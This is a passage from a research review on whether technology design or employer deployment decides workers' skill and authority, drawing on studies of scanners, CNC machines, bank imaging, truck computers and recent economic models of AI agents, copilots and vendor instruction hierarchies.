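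Black and colleagues then tried other starting points and measured how much of the useful knowledge each department had after nine simulated months. The measure combined the technologists' skill at scanning with the radiologists' skill at diagnosis. When both groups began with little expertise, the department reached 99% of its potential. When highly expert radiologists worked with inexperienced technologists, it reached 55%. On this account, control of the scanner would be a deployment effect, because a hospital could change who had it by choosing different people for the first weeks, without altering the machine.

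The simulation shows that a modest difference in staffing could have been enough to make the two departments develop differently. But it is not an independent test of the explanation, because Black and colleagues inferred the starting values from Barley's descriptions and revised the model by comparing its results with the patterns he had reported.

### Machine tools in several countries

In 1986 Maryellen Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries, some of them her own, of how managers designed machining jobs around programmable equipment. She found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little evidence of a general rise in skill. Some managers followed Taylor's scientific management. Others took one of two participative approaches, which she called technocentric and worker-centred. Each approach had different implications for workers' skills and for how well a company could use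 the flexibility of its machines.

Kelley thought several factors could explain the differences between cases, including the industrial relations system, how the company had organised work before, and unexpected technical or logistical trouble with the equipment. These factors all belong to the workplace or its country, but Kelley also listed the form of the technology. "Programmable" covers both the older tape-controlled machines and CNC, which differ in how easily a machinist can program them, so managers cannot account for all the variation in a review that includes both.

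*Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (1983), by Arndt Sorge, Gert Hartmann and colleagues, made a more controlled comparison of British and West German companies that used CNC machines, matching companies of similar size that made similar batches. The British companies more often gave programming to a separate office, while the West German companies more often left at least part of it to the shop floor. West Germany trained far more of its industrial workers through apprenticeships, so its managers could more easily find machinists who could program. An employer's choice of who programmed the machines therefore depended partly on a training system that neither the employer nor the machine's maker controlled.

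American evidence from the same period is more mixed. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, studied seven small metalworking shops and three large manufacturers. In *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984), OTA concluded that nothing inherent in the technology made any one way of organising work "imperative". Yet at the companies it visited, numerically controlled machines were less challenging to operate than conventional ones, while maintenance had become more challenging.

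Operators' work could have become less challenging because of the machines' design or because managers thought alike. Burnes (1985), in *The Impact of New Technology on Job Design and Work Organisation*, gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Burnes studied nine engineering companies in South Yorkshire that had introduced CNC machines, and concluded that scientific management still guided how companies chose to use them. The beliefs, self-interest and power of the people involved also mattered, and some were "dazzled" by the equipment.

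Differences between sites can be just as hard to interpret. Two of OTA's small shops programmed their machines in APT, the language the Air Force had insisted on, while a shop with ten employees used Easy Cam. If machinists wrote more of the programs in one shop than in another, the reason might have been the manager or the software.

### Two floors of a bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) held both the technology and the employer constant by studying two departments of a large American bank (pseudonym "Cabot Bank"). In 1994, the bank began making digital images of cheques and using software to read the amounts. Over fifteen months from April 1998, the researchers conducted 25 interviews with workers, supervisors and managers, observed each department for about ten hours, and examined the bank's figures on pay and productivity.

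Downstairs, the bank processed 2.8 million deposited cheques a day. Before imaging, a single proof machine operator removed the staples from a batch of cheques, keyed in each amount, checked the total against the deposit slip, and traced any error. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the cheques by itself. The bank divided the remaining tasks according to a standard template that the equipment vendor recommended. Preparers removed staples, keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read, and balancers traced errors. The system also recorded the keyers' speed, which made it easier for the bank to calculate their bonuses.

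Upstairs, clerks dealt with the 3% of cheques that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stopped payments and doubtful signatures. Each clerk had handled one kind of problem, and a cheque could pass through three or four levels before reaching someone who could decide. The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked groups of clerks what irritated them about the work, and the clerks said the bank should divide it by customer account. The bank then gave each clerk a block of accounts and all the problems on them. Most clerks moved up a pay grade after training.

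The technology determined how one task downstairs was done, since the bank bought software to read the amounts on cheques and it replaced the people who had keyed in the legible ones. But Autor and colleagues hold that managers had discretion over how to combine the remaining tasks on both floors. Downstairs, digital images made it easy to pass a cheque from one worker to the next, which gave the bank a reason to split the job. Upstairs, the same images made it easier for one clerk to see everything about an account. The vendor's template falls between design and deployment, because the equipment maker supplied it, but only as advice the bank could have declined.

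The bank reorganised the work upstairs while clerks were still handling paper cheques, and the number of clerks needed for 65,000 problem cheques a day fell from 650 to 530. Imaging then reduced it to 470. Anyone who compared the department only before and after both changes would have credited the technology with savings that came mostly from the reorganisation. However, managers had planned the reorganisation with imaging in mind, and Autor and colleagues think the managers might not have found it worthwhile otherwise.

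The clerks gained discretion over their tasks, but managers kept the power to set the rules. Managers consulted the clerks and then made the decisions themselves, and the vice-president said that people who merely did their jobs might not get cost-of-living rises. Some of the benefit also went to newcomers, as the bank began to recruit college graduates for a department where most jobs had belonged to women with only a high-school education. About 180 positions disappeared through turnover.

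The two floors are an imperfect comparison because they do different work. Regulations also limited the choices downstairs, for instance by requiring the bank to return paper cheques to the banks that had issued them. A closer match would be the same department at another bank. A Cabot manager told Autor and colleagues that some other banks with imaging had kept narrow jobs in their equivalent of the upstairs department. That contrast would show managers' discretion, but the only evidence for it is one person's remark about competitors.

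### How much room a machine leaves

*Social shaping of information infrastructure* (2018) argues that research on computer systems that follows the sociologist Anthony Giddens often describes the people in much more detail than the machines. Giddens's theory treats social structure as something that people both act within and remake, and Barley's study belongs to the same tradition. The missing detail matters for the question of control because people can take on different roles around a machine only where its particular features allow it.

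Suburban's radiologists, for example, could retreat to their office because the scanner worked without them. If the manufacturer had built it to wait for a radiologist's approval before every scan, the radiologists would have had to stay nearby, or the hospital would have had to work around the requirement. The technologists might then never have gained their autonomy. Barley's comparison shows that this scanner allowed at least two arrangements. To measure the effect of design, he would have needed a second scanner with different controls in a similar department. A researcher who placed the same AI agent in many programming teams couldn't measure that effect either, however much the teams' roles varied.

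A few cases also cannot show how common each arrangement is. OTA deliberately chose leading users of automation, which may have designed jobs more carefully than most companies. Researchers have some incentive to write about contrasting pairs, since two hospitals that used a scanner in the same way would have made a less interesting article. Kelley later surveyed American manufacturing plants to find out how often machinists programmed their own machines, and published the study in 1990.

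## Statistics on machines, skills and authority

Kelley surveyed production managers in 1986 and 1987 at a random sample of American manufacturing plants in 21 industries. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she compared plants that let blue-collar machinists program their machines with plants that did not. Programming is useful to count because it involves both skill and discretion.

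Kelley used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic of a plant changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the others stay constant. She examined four groups of characteristics: the technology and product market, the plant's internal job ladders, the institutions governing labour-management relations, and the size and complexity of the organisation. Technology and the product market did not by themselves determine who programmed. Small plants in small firms tended to give machinists the most opportunity, whatever their equipment and products. This supports Kuttner, who had argued from experience that small job shops depended on machinists. It contradicts labour market segmentation theory, which holds that large firms usually offer the jobs with training and prospects.

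The effect of shop size may reflect necessity as much as managers' attitudes, since a shop with ten employees can hardly staff a separate programming office. Design could also explain some of the apparent effect of size, if small shops bought machines that were easier to program and the survey did not fully measure the difference.

Kelley later found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming, and that unionised plants were more efficient than non-union ones. If letting machinists program saves money, cost alone does not explain why other managers refused. But plants with unusually able machinists might have been efficient under any arrangement, and they would also have had the most reason to let them program.

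### Machining jobs over thirty years

In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, Keefe (1991) used wage surveys of American machinery manufacturers to trace the skill levels of 57 machining jobs over thirty years in which numerical control spread. Average skill fell by 1% on one measure and did not change significantly on another. Keefe concluded that the figures supported neither the writers who expected the technology to raise skill nor those, like Braverman, who expected it to lower skill.

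The change may be so small partly because the machines spread slowly. If one job in ten moved to numerical control and each of those jobs lost a tenth of its skill, the average would fall by only 1%. Keefe's result is therefore good evidence against a large loss of skill across the industry, but weaker evidence about the people who ran the new machines.

A trend in average skill also cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of everything else that changed over thirty years. Comparing plants that bought the machines with plants that did not raises the selection problem. In *Automation After the Assembly Line*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) estimated each industry's exposure to CNC from the tools it had owned before CNC existed, rather than from employers' own purchases.

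The study started with a 1958 inventory of machine tools in American metalworking. Toolmakers computerised some kinds of tool much earlier than others. Computer numerical control (CNC) models made up half of Japan's lathe exports by value in 1976, but half of its grinding machine exports only around 1992, partly because grinding is harder to automate. An industry that relied on lathes in 1958 was therefore exposed to CNC sooner than one that relied on grinding machines.

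Boustan and colleagues calculated each industry's exposure to CNC tools for each year. For each type of tool, they took the CNC share of exports from Japan, Germany and Italy up to that year and multiplied it by the tool's share of the industry's 1958 tool stock. They then added up the results. If lathes and grinding machines each made up half of an industry's stock, and CNC models accounted for 80% of lathe exports and 20% of grinding-machine exports, the industry's exposure would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. They left out American toolmakers, who might have been responding to what American manufacturers wanted. They compared changes within seven metalworking industries from 1968 to 2009, after removing fixed differences between industries and any trend common to them all.

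In 1990, aircraft manufacturing was about ten percentage points more exposed than the motor industry. A ten-point increase in exposure went with a 7% fall in production workers but a 25% rise in total employment among men. The rise came from male college graduates, whose numbers increased by 86%, while the number of men with only a high-school diploma fell by 7% and the number without one fell by 8%. When Boustan and colleagues added industries outside metalworking for comparison, the gain in total employment disappeared, but the shift towards graduates remained.

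More graduates could mean that metalworking had become more demanding for everyone in it, or that companies had moved the planning from machinists to engineers in an office, as Braverman described. Boustan and colleagues found a decline in occupations made up of routine tasks and a rise in those that involve abstract reasoning. Those findings fit both explanations, and the researchers did not measure who decided how to cut a part.

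They also found that exposure to CNC was associated with falling employment among non-union workers and rising employment among workers with union coverage. Industrial unions in this period usually accepted new machines in return for job guarantees, so bargaining may have softened the effect of the technology. However, unionised firms may have bought fewer CNC machines, or workers may have moved into unionised jobs for protection. The 1958 inventory helps explain why some industries got CNC early, but not why some workers had a union. Because the estimates describe CNC as American employers used it, they combine the effects of design with those of deployment.

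### What an average near zero can hide

Keefe's result is consistent with two histories. Numerical control may have left every machinist's job about as skilled as before. Or half the shops may have taught their machinists to program while the other half reduced them to loading parts, so that the gains and losses cancelled out. Braverman would be wrong about the first history but right about half the shops in the second. Differences between shops would also be the main sign of a deployment effect, and averaging removes them. Kelley's 1986 case review found mixed outcomes, which makes the second history more plausible.

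Gains and losses in skill can also cancel out inside a single company. Peter Cappelli, a management professor who reviewed this research in 1996, gave the example of a design department where new technology takes much of the skill out of drafting, while the company employs fewer drafters and more engineers. The department's average skill may rise even though the drafter's job has become worse. Earlier studies of CNC, as summarised by Boustan and colleagues, found both losses and gains in skill. Keefe found that machine shops replaced machinists with machine tenders, while Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw found in 2007 that firms with CNC required more skill of newly hired operators. A shop could do both by employing fewer machinists and expecting more of the remaining operators.

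Researchers also have difficulty measuring the skill in a job. Many American studies have used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue in which analysts described and rated about 12,000 jobs. Cappelli doubted that the analysts had re-examined every job for each new edition, and suspected that they tried to keep their reports consistent over time. If he was right, a rating could stay the same after the work had changed. Job titles are also unreliable. Managers sometimes promote people on paper to get them a pay rise, and in about half of cases an employee and the employer name different occupations for the same job.

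*A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work* (Adler and Borys, 1994) combines the dictionary's ratings with the 1980 census, which counted 20.3 million employees in manufacturing. It measures mechanisation mainly by the value of equipment per worker. More mechanised industries scored higher on some characteristics of work and lower on others. To add these up, Adler and Borys weighted each characteristic by the extra pay it brought, after allowing for other influences on wages. The total showed a slight upgrading in the more mechanised industries.

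But their method gave an occupation the same ratings in every industry, so the upgrading could come only from a change in the mix of occupations, as in Adler's earlier calculation. Weighting by wages also favours whatever employers pay for, so if they pay little extra for the freedom to decide how to do a job, workers could lose that freedom with almost no effect on the total. Cappelli reports that Spenner's reviews of the aggregate studies found perhaps a small rise in the complexity of work, but no clear result for autonomy.

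### Tools that inform and tools that connect

Economists have also measured authority directly, by asking who makes particular decisions. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013), Bloom, Garicano and colleagues did this for about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They expected two kinds of computer system to have opposite effects on authority. Systems that make information easier to get should let people solve more problems themselves, while systems that make communication easier should lead people to refer more problems to their managers.

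In 2006, interviewers for Bloom and colleagues asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Bloom and colleagues combined the answers into an index of the plant manager's autonomy. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. Workers mostly decided both in only about 8% of plants.

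Bloom and colleagues took data on each firm's technologies from a marketing company's records. They treated two of these technologies as information tools. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's data on orders, stocks, production and finance into one system. A plant manager might use it to find a new supplier after a fire at the old one. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software helps production workers and engineers solve technical problems. The researchers' communication tool was the intranet, a private data network linking a company's sites.

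Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with intranets, by 0.19 of a standard deviation in each case. CAD/CAM made workers about ten percentage points more likely to decide both the pace of their work and their tasks. Intranets made them about four points less likely to do so, though that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The CAD/CAM effect is large compared with the average probability of 8%, but it is based on only about eighteen firms with the software, or 3% of the 614 in that analysis.

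The opposite signs are evidence against several other explanations. Both ERP and intranets should have centralised decisions if computers mainly helped headquarters to watch its plants, and both should have decentralised them if computers mainly helped plants to co-ordinate with one another. Bloom and colleagues also argue that the signs make a hidden cause unlikely. A general liking for modern technology, for instance, could hardly explain why one went with more autonomy and the other with less, since firms with ERP were somewhat more likely to have an intranet too.

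Selection could still produce this pattern. A company that trusts its plant managers has reason to buy them better information, and one that wants to run its plants from headquarters has reason to buy better connections. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for instruments, which are factors that affect whether a firm has a technology but are not otherwise connected to how it divides authority.

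For ERP, the instrument was a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, has its headquarters. Firms farther away were less likely to have ERP. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not of other vendors' systems, as we would expect if SAP's location explained the pattern. For intranets, the instrument was the price of leased data lines, which differed between countries because governments regulated telecommunications differently. Bloom and colleagues combined this price with how heavily each industry used intranets, since high prices should matter most to industries that depend on intranets.

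Both instruments gave effects in the expected directions, but the estimates are hard to believe. ERP was estimated to raise plant managers' autonomy by almost 1.9 standard deviations, ten times the original figure, in a sample of only 161 firms. The intranet estimate was a fall of almost 2.8 standard deviations and was significant only at the 10% level. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the simpler method had understated the effect of ERP, perhaps because of errors in measuring who had it. They also acknowledge that the instruments predicted use of the technologies less strongly than they would have liked. Economists usually check this with the *F* statistic, which for a single instrument is the square of the ratio of its estimated effect to the standard error. They commonly look for at least 10, but the paper's figures give about 5 for distance and 3 for line prices. With instruments this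 weak, the directions of the estimated effects are more reliable than their sizes.

The better-supported findings, on ERP and intranets, also concern plant managers' authority relative to headquarters. A plant manager who has gained freedom from headquarters may use it to give machinists more say or less. Moreover, ERP and an intranet are different products that companies buy for different purposes. To estimate a design effect more directly, researchers would need to compare two versions of one product that differ in a few known features.

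### Two computers for the same truck

American trucking provided something close to that comparison in the late 1980s, when companies began putting computers in their trucks. A trip recorder, which cost about $500, stored a truck's speed, acceleration, fuel use and stops, and the driver handed over the data after returning to base. An electronic vehicle management system, whose hardware cost $3,000 to $4,000, also recorded how the truck was driven, but it could transmit the truck's location during the trip and let the driver and dispatcher exchange short messages. Both devices let a company monitor its drivers, but only the more expensive one let a dispatcher redirect a truck during a trip.

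Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, examined whether these functions affected who owned the trucks. A company with goods to move can use its own fleet or hire a carrier. Drivers in company fleets more often unload, sort and store the cargo as well as drive. This makes them harder to supervise, because a driver can spend extra time on the cargo and make up the time by speeding. It also makes the next load harder to plan. Managers told them that they could predict how long a simple delivery would take to within half an hour, but one that involved a lot of service only to within two or three hours.

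Using national truck surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, Baker and Hubbard found that the monitoring function moved hauls towards companies' own fleets. The location and messaging functions moved hauls towards hired carriers, which specialise in keeping trucks full. They argue that monitoring made it easier to manage jobs with a wider range of tasks, while better co-ordination increased the advantage of carriers whose drivers mostly just drove. On this account, a driver with a trip recorder might take on more kinds of work but have less discretion over how to drive. However, this change in drivers' jobs is inferred from evidence about who owned the trucks.

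Ownership affects a driver's authority more directly when the choice is whether the driver or a carrier owns the truck. Owner-operators, who own their trucks, can refuse a load and drive away. A company driver who quits has to leave the truck behind and find a way home. Carriers put up with refusals partly because owners take better care of their trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, predicted that carriers would need owner-operators less once a computer could show how a driver treated the truck.

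The data covered 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. Over those five years the share driven by owner-operators fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. In 1992 the probability of having a company driver was about 96% for trucks with a computer and 85% for similar trucks without one. The 11-percentage-point gap could easily arise because carriers chose to put computers in trucks driven by employees, whom they have more reason to monitor than drivers who would pay for any damage themselves.

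Baker and Hubbard therefore compared changes within narrow segments of the industry, such as long-distance haulage of food in refrigerated trucks based in California. Ownership by drivers fell more in segments where more trucks gained computers, especially on long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and then rest. This pattern would not be expected if computers had merely gone to segments that already used company drivers. The main estimates come from the 426 segments, out of 3,676, that had both owner-operators and company drivers in both years.

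They also checked whether monitoring changed how people drove. Trucks with computers used less fuel per mile, and the difference was larger among company drivers than among owner-operators, who already had a reason to drive carefully. This is what one would expect if monitoring substituted for the care that comes with ownership.

Comparing changes accounts for fixed differences between segments, but not for other changes that happened at the same time. For example, large carriers may have been expanding in long-distance haulage for unrelated reasons and brought both computers and company drivers. Still, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of firms in a single year. The contrast between monitoring and messaging also connects the effect to particular features of the device.

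Those features affected drivers' authority through carriers' decisions. The computer made company drivers a better bargain, so carriers used more of them. It did not determine who owned a truck, and in 1992 about a tenth of owner-operators on the longest hauls had the computer. A contract that reserved some hauls for owner-operators could have limited the shift to company drivers without any change to the device.

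## Economic models of who chooses a tool's design

The figures on trucks and machine tools combine the maker's choices with the employer's. A researcher can separate the two in an economic model by assuming that every employer organises work as it likes, then changing one feature of the tool and working out who ends up in which job and at what pay. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions, but it gives conditions under which design would matter even if employers had complete freedom over deployment.

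### AI that can work alone and AI that can only advise

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) built a model of this kind that varies whether AI can do a job by itself. Each job poses a problem of unknown difficulty, and people differ in knowledge, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of problems they can solve. Firms have at most two levels. Workers do the routine work and take problems they cannot solve to a solver, a more knowledgeable person who handles only those problems. Each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)] workers with knowledge *z*. More knowledgeable workers ask less often, so a solver can support more of them.

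The model then adds AI with a fixed level of knowledge. Firms can run more copies of it than people could ever work with. Employers can use autonomous AI as a worker (a co-worker) or as a solver (a copilot). They can use non-autonomous AI only as a copilot, either because its makers could not build AI that works alone or because a regulator forbids it.

Suppose a question takes half a unit of a solver's time, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a finished job is worth 1, and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Two people who know nothing will ask about every problem, so one copy of the AI has just enough time to help both, and together they finish 1.7 jobs on average. If the AI is autonomous, that copy could earn 0.85 by working alone, so the firm has to pay 0.85 for it, and the two workers get 0.425 each from the rest. If the AI can only advise, the surplus copies have no other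 use, so competition drives the price of a copy to zero and the two workers split the full 1.7, getting 0.85 each.

For a person who can solve every problem, the comparison comes out the other way. An autonomous AI worker gets stuck on 15% of its problems, so this person has time to support 13⅓ of them. Every job gets finished, each copy costs 0.85, and the person keeps 0.15 from each, or 2 in total. Copilot-only AI cannot do the routine work for such an expert, and it competes with experts as an adviser. Solving the equations of Ide and Talamàs for this example gives the following pay at the two extremes:

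| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Copilot-only AI | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Total output is higher with autonomous AI because copies not needed as advisers do jobs themselves instead of sitting idle. Whoever owns the computing power receives what those copies earn.

In this model, the least knowledgeable people do routine work and ask an AI for help under both kinds of AI, but they earn twice as much when the AI can only be a copilot. An employer that buys an autonomous agent and uses it only as a copilot still has to pay what the agent could earn elsewhere, so no single employer can bring about the copilot-only wage by changing how it deploys the AI. Someone would have to limit the AI's design for every employer at once.

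An AI tool's design also changes people's roles. Without AI, the most knowledgeable 24% of people in the example work as solvers, spending their time on other people's problems. With copilot-only AI, the bottom 73% take their questions to the AI, and only about the top 2% still work as solvers. The design that most helps the pay of the least knowledgeable therefore also removes most of the human solvers. Autonomous AI of the same ability also pushes some solvers back into routine work. If autonomous AI knows only as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and moves some workers up into solving, but the least knowledgeable people can end up worse off than with no AI.

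Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which AI helped the least skilled workers most tested copilots, and that the results may not extend to agents. But their model leaves out much of what the dispute over control is about. Its employers want only output, nobody bargains, and nobody gains or loses knowledge by doing a job. It also assumes that there is more work than people and AI together can do. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone in the model who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

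### Why a vendor might limit autonomy

That model takes as given whether the AI has autonomy. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Delegation and Oversight*, asks what a vendor would choose to sell. The vendor offers a menu of products, each with a price, an interface, and a limit on how much of a task the AI may carry out. A basic interface is a text box. A richer one, which might add structured forms, permission settings, activity logs and approval controls, helps the AI do what the user meant.

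Users differ in what Caro-Burnett calls readiness, the value they get from handing work over. The vendor cannot observe it. A user who keeps a task gets a value of 1 from it. A user with a readiness of 3 who delegates the whole task, and loses 0.5 to the AI's errors, gets 2.5, a gain of 1.5. If the product lets users delegate at most 40% of the task, the gain falls to 0.6.

Caro-Burnett proves that, under certain assumptions about how users and the AI's reliability vary, a vendor profits most by including more tools for guiding the agent in the versions that allow it more autonomy. Errors do more harm to people who delegate more, so these people will also pay more for tools that prevent errors. A vendor could reasonably do the reverse, though less profitably under those assumptions, by giving the readiest users an autonomous agent with few tools, on the view that they need less help, and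 everyone else many tools and little autonomy.

The vendor may also limit a product to less than is technically possible and legal in order to protect the price of another product. If the cheap version could do more, some buyers of the expensive version would switch to it, and the vendor would have to cut the expensive version's price to keep them. This motive differs from the one Braverman and Noble attributed to designers, since the vendor here has no interest in who controls the work, but the limit affects workers in the same way.

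To see whether real products follow the pattern, Caro-Burnett collected documentation on 35 AI products and configurations in May 2026 and had the language model GPT-5.5 score each on eight autonomy features and eight interface features. The correlation between the average autonomy and interface scores was 0.55 across all 35, and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial products. For instance, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 0.90 for autonomy and 0.81 for its interface, while Google's Gemini chatbot scored 0.22 and 0.17.

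The higher figure comes largely from the contrast between chatbots and the other products. Without the four chatbots among the 14 products, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46. Caro-Burnett also chose the examples to illustrate variety, and some features count towards both scores, which pushes the correlation up. The specialised products fit the pattern less well. Compliance copilots for large companies scored 0.85 for their interface but only 0.43 for autonomy. Caro-Burnett suggests that this may be because large customers can negotiate permissions, monitoring and limits on autonomy, while individuals and small businesses accept the options offered. If so, a large employer helps shape a tool's design as well as its deployment, while a small one may have to accept a design made for other people.

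The harder problem in applying the model to work is that it assumes the buyer is also the user, who weighs the loss of control from delegating a task against the gain. At work the employer pays, so a programmer's wish to keep a task counts in the decision only if ignoring it hurts the employer, for example through a resignation or worse code. The programmer may not control the interface either. An employer can let only managers change the permission settings and can use activity logs to monitor staff. In a workplace, a high score for interface richness could therefore accompany either more or less control for the worker.

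### Keeping the sign-off and losing the decision

A worker who has an approval button may still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who has the right to overrule. The more effort each of them puts in, the more likely they are to learn what the possible projects are worth. A superior who learns this picks the best project. One who doesn't is better off approving the proposal than choosing blindly, because some of the alternatives would do serious harm. In that case, the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. Taylor's machinists were in this position until his metal-cutting experiments gave managers the information they needed to use the rights they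 already had.

Like those managers before the experiments, a programmer who reviews an agent's code has the right to decide but lacks information. In the model, the superior's benefit from checking a little more is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *e* is the chance that the subordinate has worked out which option it prefers, and *α* is the average share of the value of the superior's own best option that this choice would deliver. If *α* is 0.8 and the agent finds its preferred solution half the time, the benefit of checking is 60% of the value of the best option. If the agent improves and finds it 95% of the time, the benefit falls to 24%. The programmer then has less reason to check, so more of the agent's choices go through as proposed, even though the approval button works as before.

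Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload, too many people for one superior to supervise, and urgent decisions. When a programmer reviews an AI agent's work, the employer sets all of these by deciding how many changes the programmer must clear by evening. The tool's maker influences how hard it is for the programmer to become informed, by deciding whether to show test results and rejected alternatives or only the finished code. If a union won its members the right to reject an agent's work, they would have formal authority. To give them real authority, the union would also need to bargain over how many changes they must review, and it might need a different tool.

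Several recent papers apply the distinction to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for an outcome they could not control. Adding explanations or confidence scores has not reliably made people and AI perform better together. Only observation can establish how much programmers check and whether experienced ones check more than new ones.

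Employers have a reason to leave real decisions with their staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect their superior to overrule them. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a related model in which a firm may leave decisions with its employees even when an AI would make them better, because employees who no longer decide stop investing in their own judgement. The firm would do this only as long as it still needed their judgement for something.

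### Whether markets undersupply tools for experts

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make the broader claim that vendors build too few tools that raise the value of what workers know. They divide technologies into five categories and illustrate most of them with electricians. A labour-augmenting technology, such as an electric cable stripper, makes workers faster at what they already do. A capital-augmenting technology improves the machine, for instance by making the stripper lighter and faster. An automating technology, such as a robot that installs cable, takes over the task and makes the expertise behind it obsolete. An expertise-levelling technology, such as the pulse oximeter, lets less trained people do work that used to require experts. With an oximeter, a medical technician can measure blood oxygen without a laboratory. Technologies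 in the fifth category create new tasks, as fibre-optic networks did for electricians who learned to install them. Acemoglu and colleagues count only this category as unambiguously "pro-worker", because the others can lower the pay of at least some people who already have the skill.

They also imagine two different tools for the same aircraft maintenance work. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person which part to inspect and what to do to it. The other uses a trained mechanic's photographs and notes to suggest tests, but leaves the diagnosis to the mechanic. Either tool would keep aircraft flying, but with the first, an airline would have no reason to keep paying certified mechanics, whose median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024.

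Acemoglu and colleagues raise the objection that the market ought to supply the second tool if it is as good for the airline. Their best answer concerns rents, the part of a worker's pay that exceeds what he or she could earn elsewhere. Suppose that a firm produces a surplus of 100 and that its workers, who are hard to replace, get 40 of it. A tool that makes them easy to replace might reduce the surplus to 90 and their share to 20. The firm would still buy it, because the owners' share would rise from 60 to 70. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks that carry high rents. Ford's decision to give up its machinists' cheap programming method before contract talks is consistent with this explanation, though Ford did it without changing the machine.

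Developers have their own incentives. They build what buyers ask for, their existing business is in automation, and start-ups often hope to sell to the large AI companies or build on their systems. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI researchers have long considered the field's highest goal to be machines that surpass people at everything. They admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how much investment goes to each kind of tool. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they say only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

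The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, finds the definition of pro-worker AI unstable. Expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it will lower its price, and by that standard universal schooling was a mixed blessing for workers. He also sees no market failure in AI as clear as the failure to price pollution from fossil fuels. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes up both points and adds that businesses close to the work are better placed than officials to judge which tools will be profitable. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, goes further and defends automation outright. It argues that society gains whenever it can produce the same output with less labour, and that people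 freed from dull or painful jobs can move to work with more autonomy.

Gans is right that the definition protects scarcity as well as skill. But the argument about rents answers his question about the market failure, at least in principle. When the firm in the example buys its tool, it counts the 20 that its workers lose as a gain, although the economy is 10 worse off. We have no measurement of how often AI buyers face such a choice. ITIF's argument resembles Adler's, in that work as a whole may improve while particular people lose control of theirs. And if buyers demand whatever is profitable, as the critics hold, vendors will still build tools to suit employers, who will consider a worker's discretion only where it affects profit.

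One of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples weakens their case for design. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that advises cleaners on their tasks, checks the finished work with computer vision, and sends them back if something is wrong. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call Companion potentially pro-worker but not Flex, yet they guess that the technology is much the same and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They cannot rule out that employers will find it more profitable to use Companion like Flex. Whether an employer could do that with the product as sold depends on its settings, who may change them, and what it records about the cleaner.

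## What AI products settle before a worker opens them

An employer could use Empowerment Companion like Amazon Flex only if the product's settings allowed it. Vendors' documents show many of the settings in AI products and who may change them. Usually only the vendor can retrain the model or add a way to take over from an agent halfway through a task. The employer decides who gets the tool, which files it may open and what standing instructions it follows. The worker decides how to word a request and controls any settings the employer has left open. Any of the three could control some features. Permission settings, which Caro-Burnett counted when scoring 35 AI products, give a programmer more control only if the programmer may change them.

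### The order of authority that vendors train into models

In ordinary software, menus determine what each person can do. A product built on a language model also receives written instructions, often from several people, and these can conflict. Vendors therefore train their models to rank instructions by who wrote them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. OpenAI calls a business that builds a product on its models a "developer," while Anthropic uses the term "operator."

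| Level | Who writes the instruction | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | Only OpenAI's own rules |
| Developer | The operator, along with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI's rules; the operator can also replace the defaults |
| User | The person using the product, along with some defaults from OpenAI | Rules from OpenAI or the operator; the user can also replace the defaults |
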